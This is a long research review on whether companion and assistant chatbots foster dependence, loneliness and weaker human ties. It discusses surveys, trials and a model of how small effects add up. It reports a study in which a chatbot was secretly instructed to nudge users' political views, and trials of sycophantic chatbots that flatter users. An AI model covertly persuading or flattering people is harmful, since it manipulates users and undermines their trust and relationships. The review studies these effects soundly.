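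Some of the questionnaires used to measure AI dependence may mix up emotional and practical dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers either adapt these questionnaires from scales for other technologies, such as social media, or write their own. A programmer who would feel restless without a chatbot because she couldn't finish her work on time might get the same score as someone who can't bear to spend an evening without its company. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) describes research in which people felt "incomplete" when they couldn't use AI, which could reflect either kind of dependence.

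*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by separating how people use a companion from how that use affects them. Emotional reliance means turning to an AI for support, and it can be harmless. It becomes overreliance when, for example, it grows compulsive or exclusive, or people start leaving important judgements to the AI. Relational harm is a bad outcome of the relationship, such as distress or isolation.

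They looked for these in 114 conversation histories from Replika and Character.AI users, excluding pure role-play. At least one of 14 behaviours they associate with overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. Most of the instances were mild. Sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion made up 62% of them, while compulsively returning to the chatbot appeared once. As in Phang and colleagues' data, a few people accounted for much of the total, and five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed these behaviours.

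The categories of reliance and harm overlap, because the list of harms includes dependency and attachment. If someone repeatedly seeks comfort from a chatbot, coders can record both emotional dependence as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, so a link between the two is partly a result of the definitions. The harm category is also broad enough to include discomfort that may have been good for the person. For example, it includes the bad feelings of a woman who realised, after talking to her chatbot, that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests.

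Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to look for patterns across conversations, but their data show little about how overreliance develops because half of the histories with usable dates covered less than about two and a half hours.

### Grief when a companion changes

An attachment may become visible only when something disrupts it. In February 2023, Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play, and some users felt that their companion had rejected them. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than its predecessor. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

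Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts that expressed sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of posts about this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

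These percentages describe posts, and a forum can become much more negative without most of its members feeling worse. If 13 of every 100 posts are usually negative, 40 more complaints would raise the share to 38%, even if everyone else posted as before. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are not typical and that the words in a post are not a clinical assessment. Still, the posts about loss seem to be more than ordinary complaints about a product.

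They are good evidence that some people had formed a bond, but weaker evidence of dependence. People grieve for things that were good for them, and De Freitas thinks an attachment to AI can bring benefits such as a sense of security. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress may be an expected response when a company suddenly withdraws a source of support. A man whose AI companion helped him through a bereavement might be heartbroken to lose it even if he had never felt compelled to use it.

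The grief does reveal a risk that none of his conversations would show. Each conversation might have helped him, but together they could still leave him vulnerable to a company's decision. An evaluator who read every transcript from before the update would find nothing harmful, because the harm depends on what the company does next.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes a way to tell an understandable loss from something more worrying. Researchers would test whether people who can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes go on to have lasting distress or trouble with daily life, beyond what their general dependence on AI would predict. They would have to measure people's attachment before an update and follow them for months afterwards, because someone who is miserable for a fortnight and then recovers would look much the same at first as someone who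 doesn't recover.

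## Do repeated chatbot conversations weaken people's ties with one another?

A person's conversations with a chatbot may displace the calls that keep her friendships going. If she comes to rely on the chatbot and then loses it, she will probably recover more slowly without those friends.

It is hard to tell whether chatbot conversations displace human contact, because people who are already lonely may be the ones who turn to chatbots. In a French survey by the research centre CRÉDOC, 40% of people who used AI for emotional or social purposes said they often or always felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else.

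### What Character.AI users report

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*). Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

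People who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on a measure of well-being than people who used the app equally intensively for other reasons. The gap was larger among intensive users. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.4 at average intensity, 0.7 one standard deviation above average and 0.1 one standard deviation below. But this pattern disappeared when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, so it may not be reliable.

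More intensive chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being. The intensity scale includes questions about feeling proud of using chatbots, so it may partly measure enthusiasm for them.

Stanford's summary, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), goes further than the paper. It reports that people with few offline ties "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", but the researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't compare loneliness before and after. The summary also links intense use to poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the paper's own model, more intense use went with higher well-being in this group, and the link was stronger than among people with large networks. The paper does support the claim that using chatbots for companionship didn't make up for having few friends.

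In a later study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier.

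Spending less time with other people appears to explain only part of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is the main explanation. In their estimates for intensity of use, reduced in-person time accounts for about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being, while the remaining direct link accounts for −0.06. The direct link was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it is zero.

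The researchers also measured in-person time only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether chatbot use led people to see less of their friends or the reverse. Only 37% of the original users took part in the second survey, and the most intensive users were less likely to return.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

More frequent surveys can help show whether chatbot use comes before or after loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 26% to 30% of them used chatbots socially at any one time, such as for conversation or advice about life decisions.

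The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. One measure was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months. People who felt more isolated on this measure used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict a significant loss of connection.

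Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while a sense of being socially connected is closer to a stable self-image and harder to shift. This is plausible, and it makes the second result weak evidence that chatbots are harmless, because researchers will struggle to find anything that affects a measure that hardly changes in four months. But a single question is a rough measure, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

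Even if the link does run both ways, loneliness need not keep growing. Suppose 10 extra points of isolation raise someone's chatbot use by 2 points, and those 2 points add 0.4 points of isolation. The next round adds only 0.016. The feedback makes isolation slightly worse, but isolation would grow without limit only if each round added at least as much as the one before. Stanford's summary warns of a "vicious circle", but neither of these surveys shows one that keeps growing.

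Some other event in people's lives could also explain the links in both surveys, although Folk and Dunn asked about several such events, including breakups and moves. An experiment avoids this problem.

### Asking people to talk to a chatbot every day

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) ran the largest experiment, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

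People in the chatbot group ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and reported feeling more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time with friends and family. Yet on average they rated the conversations pleasant.

With so many participants, even a very small effect can be statistically significant. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers assumed that 8,000 people would finish and calculated that this would let them reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An increase in loneliness of that size would make the average person in the chatbot group lonelier than about 52% of the control group.

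The plan set out opposing predictions. Talking through personal concerns might help people cope and so make them more sociable, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems. A chatbot might also replace conversations with friends, or take the user's side in a quarrel and make it harder to repair. The results favour the predictions of harm, but they don't distinguish the effect of dwelling on problems from that of replacing friends. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out.

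Part of the effect could come from thinking about one's feelings for 28 days in a row rather than from the chatbot, because the researchers asked one group to discuss personal matters every day and gave the other group no daily task. Adding a third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have shown how much the AI contributed.

A smaller trial did include a diary group. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers designed to behave like a caring friend. Others texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

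Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to return a person's empathy, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else.

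The researchers stress that they did not find that chatbots make people lonelier, but their trial does not rule it out. With about 100 students in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so this trial could easily have missed a harm that the French one was large enough to find.

It also gave students a stranger who had agreed to text them every day, which most lonely people don't have. Freeland Fisher makes this point in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, where she writes that humans are better companions than bots "only if we ask people to show up". Someone choosing between a chatbot and an evening alone faces a different choice from the students. Dunn, too, thinks AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

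### Do friends suffer by comparison?

A chatbot could also weaken a friendship without taking time from it, by changing what people expect of their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Everyone with a chatbot was to have 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be doing something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement is most likely to matter in those cases.

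People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, equivalent to 19 in every 100 people answering one point lower. People who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend significantly less time with others.

The proposed explanation is that the chatbot changed their standard of comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. Among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, although they didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. For example, a woman's sister might listen while cooking dinner and sometimes disagree. The woman may consider her a good listener until she gets used to a chatbot that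 makes her feel understood immediately, whatever she tells it. Talking to her sister then becomes less satisfying, even though her sister hasn't changed.

In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This is suggestive, but the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, not the gap. Someone annoyed with her friends for another reason might report both a narrower gap and less satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that sycophantic chatbots lead people to blame the others in their quarrels. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation had no such effect, though twelve conversations might.

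Some of the change appears after a single conversation. In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. After the sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26). This second feeling could eventually reduce contact, since people often ring friends to talk something over.

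In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot also became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. This shift appeared early and persisted, which is good evidence that the effect lasts while people keep using the chatbot, but not that it grows with each conversation. People did feel increasingly understood by the chatbot, even though it kept no memory of earlier sessions.

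People may choose a sycophantic chatbot if they can. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to try all three styles without labels and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with about a third if people had no preference. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so these are first impressions, and people in the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots later revised theirs.

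### Two weeks without an assistant

Most people use AI assistants for work and information more than for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such use affects friendship by taking the assistants away. They recruited 625 ChatGPT users, 84.4% of whom used it most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations they collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

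Half the participants, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations), saw people in person more often (0.18) and felt they had more social support (0.10). The gap between the groups in how many people they talked to each day widened over the two weeks.

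The two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they worked, though if an assistant saves people time at work, one might expect losing it to leave them less time for friends. In written answers, some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. About 8% mentioned turning to people in this way and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, while 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

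Someone who wants a recipe might call their mother, and the call may last half an hour. If an assistant supplies the recipe in two minutes, that reason to call is gone. Nobody reading the exchange would see anything wrong with it, or anything to do with the user's social life. This makes it harder to spot when ordinary use displaces human contact than when a companion chatbot does, because companion transcripts at least show that the user wants company.

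People who used ChatGPT for longer each day also did not benefit more from stopping, which counts against the simplest account of displacement, in which every minute with AI is a minute lost to friends. The benefit was larger for people who had held an account for longer. The coefficients imply that loneliness fell by roughly 0.2 standard deviations for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and barely fell for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer.

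Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over the years. This would fit a cumulative harm in which people slowly lose the habit of asking one another for things. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. People also estimated their own daily minutes, and the trial admitted only those who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so it may have missed an effect of heavier use.

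*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users, found that over time people treated ChatGPT as a companion more often and disclosed more personal information. Some of the benefit that long-standing users got from stopping might therefore come from losing a companion they had not meant to acquire.

Two weeks after the break ended, the group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Only 442 people answered that survey, and the researchers used a different statistical model, so the result doesn't establish that the benefit grew. But it is encouraging that a difference lasted. Many of these people apparently had friends and colleagues they could start talking to again.

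The trial had several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. If the money or a sense of achievement had cheered people up generally, their mood should have improved too, but it did not improve significantly. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out people who wouldn't give it up for that amount.

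### Relief every evening, loss over the year

Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report that a companion chatbot helped about as much as interacting with another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, participants felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation, and the relief recurred when people had such conversations daily for a week.

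These results can be true even if chatbots make people lonelier over a longer period. Suppose a woman's loneliness is usually 45 on a scale from 20 to 80. Each evening a chatbot lowers it by 5 points, and by morning the effect has worn off. Because she rings people less often, her usual level also rises by half a point a week:

| Week | Before the evening's conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|
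| 0 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 47 | 42 |
| 8 | 49 | 44 |
| 12 | 51 | 46 |

Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every evening, and each conversation lowers her score on a loneliness scale by 5 points. She notices the relief, which gives her a good reason to open the app each night. But by week 12 she is lonelier after a conversation than she was before the first one. A researcher who tested her on any one evening would find the 5-point drop, but would have to follow her for months to see that her loneliness had risen overall.

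The numbers are invented, and the weekly rise of half a point is the one that needs evidence. The French trial supports some rise within a month, at least among people whom researchers asked to talk to a chatbot. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. In the woman's case, that would mean the half-point rise comes from the calls she stops making. Someone with nobody to call might get the relief without losing contact with anyone.

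### Less time together, or less pleasure in it?

The trials' results seem to conflict on whether chatbots change what people do or only how they feel about it. Fréget and colleagues found that people ate dinner alone more often, and people in the deactivation trial saw others more after they stopped using AI. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found lower satisfaction but no change in time spent with others.

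Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. In the sycophancy trial, the neutral group also had 12 conversations with a chatbot, so any time those conversations took from friends would be lost in both groups and cancel out. Comparing the groups can show what flattery adds to talking with AI, but not what talking with AI does by itself. The same limit applies to the trial of warm and cold chatbots and to the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, neither of which found a significant effect on people's social lives. The French trial and the deactivation trial could detect displacement because they compared more AI use with less, and both found it.

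The type of question may also matter, because inaccurate answers make a small change harder to detect. Fréget and colleagues asked how many dinners people had eaten alone in the past seven days, which is fairly easy to count. People may be less accurate when they estimate how much time they spent with others.

Lower satisfaction might also come before reduced contact. If a woman finds her sister slightly less rewarding to talk to, she may keep up their weekly call for months out of habit before she starts to skip it. Three weeks would be too short to see this. No trial has yet followed people long enough to find out whether those who become less satisfied with their friends later see less of them.

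These studies also asked only the users. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends time with a chatbot instead of other people, those people lose her company too. If the woman stops making her weekly call to her sister, the sister may become lonelier without ever having used a chatbot.

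## When do repeated small influences fail to add up?

Repeated small influences can fail to add up when each wears off before the next arrives, or when they come so rarely that there is little to add up. In other cases they may accumulate, as when a woman finds her sister a little less rewarding to talk to each month and eventually stops ringing her. A recent field experiment on political persuasion helps show when small influences fail to accumulate, because it repeated a weak influence for eight weeks and compared the result with that of a single strong one.

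### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and invited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when a subject such as jobs or taxes gave it a natural opening. The others used the chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these others to have one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, and 514 of the 632 answered that survey.

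Eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hints shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the conversation shifted it by 21.

Weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no clear growth in the effect. This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it seems, because after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

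### Too few hints, or hints that don't build up?

People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them. Those the chatbot was pushing towards the policy averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those it was pushing away averaged 1.8, including people who had none. Some mentions were so hedged that they hardly counted as arguments, and only 44% of the group heard the chatbot argue its assigned side.

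The shortage of hints explains part of the small total. If the instruction affected only people who heard an argument, the effect on them was about 0.07 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the hints were also weak. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

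It is harder to tell whether a second or third hint added anything to the first. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The top third by predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the bottom third averaged 0.78. The effect was no larger in the top third.

The test was too weak to show whether hints accumulate. People in the stealth group had 1.2 persuasive conversations on average, so if the effects added up, each conversation was worth about 0.028 standard deviations. The extra 1.1 conversations would then have increased the effect by only 0.03. Across the range of predicted openings, that is a rise of roughly 0.014 for each standard deviation of predicted openings. The confidence interval for this rise ran from −0.045 to 0.038, so the result is compatible with hints that add up fully and with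 hints that don't add up at all.

So the experiment supports the explanation that people heard few arguments and weak ones. It can't show what fifty hints would have done.

The hints may have worn off. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the chatbot an opening for a hint in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 among those who had done so in the week before it. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and people who had recently talked about money or work may differ from the rest in other ways.

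### How fast does an influence fade?

A side experiment on the same platform gives better evidence that effects fade. Before the main study began, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

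If 60% of the effect survived three weeks, it was fading by about 16% a week. At that rate, the effect would be 0.036 after nine weeks, close to what the researchers found. The drop over the first three weeks could be due to chance, but the drop over all nine weeks is too large for that.

Other persuasion experiments suggest that fading slows down. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of one conversation remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months. The effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left almost nothing. The studies used different conversations, but together they suggest that part of a change of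 mind lasts after the rest fades within weeks.

Some influences last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI-mediated conversation affected people's willingness to admit they might be wrong, and that the effect was as large after 14 days as it was immediately afterward.

An effect can grow on one measure while shrinking on another. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes an 18-day trial of a chatbot with a more relational personality. The personality increased the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days and by 30.4% in the last six, but its effect on the total time people spent with the chatbot fell from 9.3% to 2.6%.

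### When does the total level off?

A simple formula shows how fading limits a total. Suppose each exposure adds an amount *a*, and a fraction *f* of the total fades before the next exposure. If Tₙ is the total just after exposure *n*, then

Tₙ = (1 − f) × Tₙ₋₁ + a

The total, T, stops growing when the amount that fades, f × T, equals the amount that arrives, a. The limit is therefore a/f, and there is no limit if nothing fades.

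Take the invented woman whose usual loneliness rose by half a point a week because she rang people less often. The table shows her total rise if some of it faded each week, perhaps because she got used to the quiet or friends began to ring her instead:

| Share that fades each week | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 52 weeks | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | None |
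| 5% | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 16% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

How long the total takes to level off depends only on how fast it fades. If it fades by 16% a week, it comes within 5% of its limit in about 17 weeks, whether each week adds half a point or five points.

The limit also depends on how often the exposures come. In the basic income experiment, the average person encountered the topic about once every three and a half weeks. If the hints' effects faded as fast as those of the arguments about social media, nearly half of each effect would be gone before the next hint. The total could never exceed about 2.2 times the effect of a single hint, however long the hints continued. With a hint every day, the limit would be about 42 times the effect of one. A companion chatbot that someone uses every evening is much closer to the daily case, so the small total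 in this experiment offers little reassurance about companion AI.

The formula leaves out several things. If a tenth of each weekly rise never faded, that part would keep adding up without limit. The amount each exposure adds can also change. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues list reasons why repeated effects may combine to less than their sum. People get used to things, as in the month-long trial where warm chatbots lost much of their advantage in enjoyment. People may also resist. In the basic income experiment, those in the stealth group were more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Some states, such as general happiness, tend to return to a person's usual level after a disturbance.

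A total that levels off can still do lasting damage if it first crosses a threshold. If the woman's sister gives up on her once she has become three points more withdrawn, a rise that stops at 3.1 points is still enough to cause that loss.

### What a three-week trial can miss

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested for harm from companion AI by randomly assigning 183 people to text the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey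 had continued their activity, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This is some evidence that companion chatbots are not unusually habit-forming, at least for people who didn't seek one out.

The trial could easily have missed a modest harm. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.2, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial, the result would be statistically significant about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 would require nearly 1,600 people in each group.

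Its length is just as much of a problem. Suppose chatbot use adds 0.015 standard deviations of loneliness a week:

| | After 3 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.045 | 0.78 |
| 16% fades each week | 0.038 | 0.09 |

Even with a huge trial, it would be hard to tell these two cases apart after three weeks, although after a year one is a serious harm and the other is barely detectable. The null result therefore rules out a large, fast effect on the average person but provides almost no evidence about a slow one.

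That gap in the evidence doesn't justify assuming that small effects grow. Psychologists who make that assumption often cite Robert Abelson's 1985 calculation about baseball. Skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit on one attempt, but about 75% of the variation in results over 1,000 attempts, because good and bad luck cancel out. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (Berggren and Flake, 2026) shows that this calculation holds only if nothing else has a lasting influence. If other stable causes accounted for just 5% of the remaining variation, skill would explain only about 6% of the variation in results over 1,000 attempts.

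Loneliness has many stable causes, such as health, money and family, so chatbot use may never explain much of why some people are lonelier than others. It could still make each user lonelier, because a cause can do the same harm every week while explaining only a small share of the variation. But Berggren and Flake are right that anyone who claims an effect accumulates should follow people long enough to see it.

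Research on other technologies has not always found that effects grow over time. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a meta-analysis of research on video games and aggression in young people, found that studies covering longer periods reported smaller effects. An earlier meta-analysis found some evidence of the opposite, and long studies may differ from short ones in other ways, but if effects accumulated steadily, the pattern should have been clearer.

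### Small effects on many people

A small effect can matter without growing if it reaches enough people. Anvari and colleagues treat this as a separate process from accumulation through repetition, and it needs separate evidence. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, argue that researchers shouldn't simply assert that a small effect is important at scale.

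The stealth chatbot's effect on the imaginary vote was 1 percentage point, but this estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). Among ten million voters, a 1-point effect would be 100,000 votes, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects of this size could matter in a close election. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so in a real vote many of the changes would have cancelled out, whereas a company that wanted to swing the result would push everyone in the same direction.

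The same total effect can come from small changes in many people or large changes in a few. In the medical research that Berggren and Flake discuss, aspirin reduced the share of people who had a heart attack from 1.71% to 0.93%. Among a million people, that is 7,800 fewer heart attacks, which is a large benefit to 7,800 people and no benefit to most of the others.

Suppose a chatbot makes each of ten million people lonelier by 0.06 standard deviations. If 10% of them were already above some cut-off for severe loneliness, the share would rise to about 11.1%, or 110,000 more people. Those 110,000 were just below the cut-off before, and each has become only slightly lonelier, so this seems less serious than the heart attacks. But the same average could also come from 1% of users becoming lonelier by six standard deviations, or more plausibly from 6% becoming lonelier by one. Someone who doubts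 that unnoticeable losses to different people add up to anything serious should still worry about the 600,000 people in that last case.
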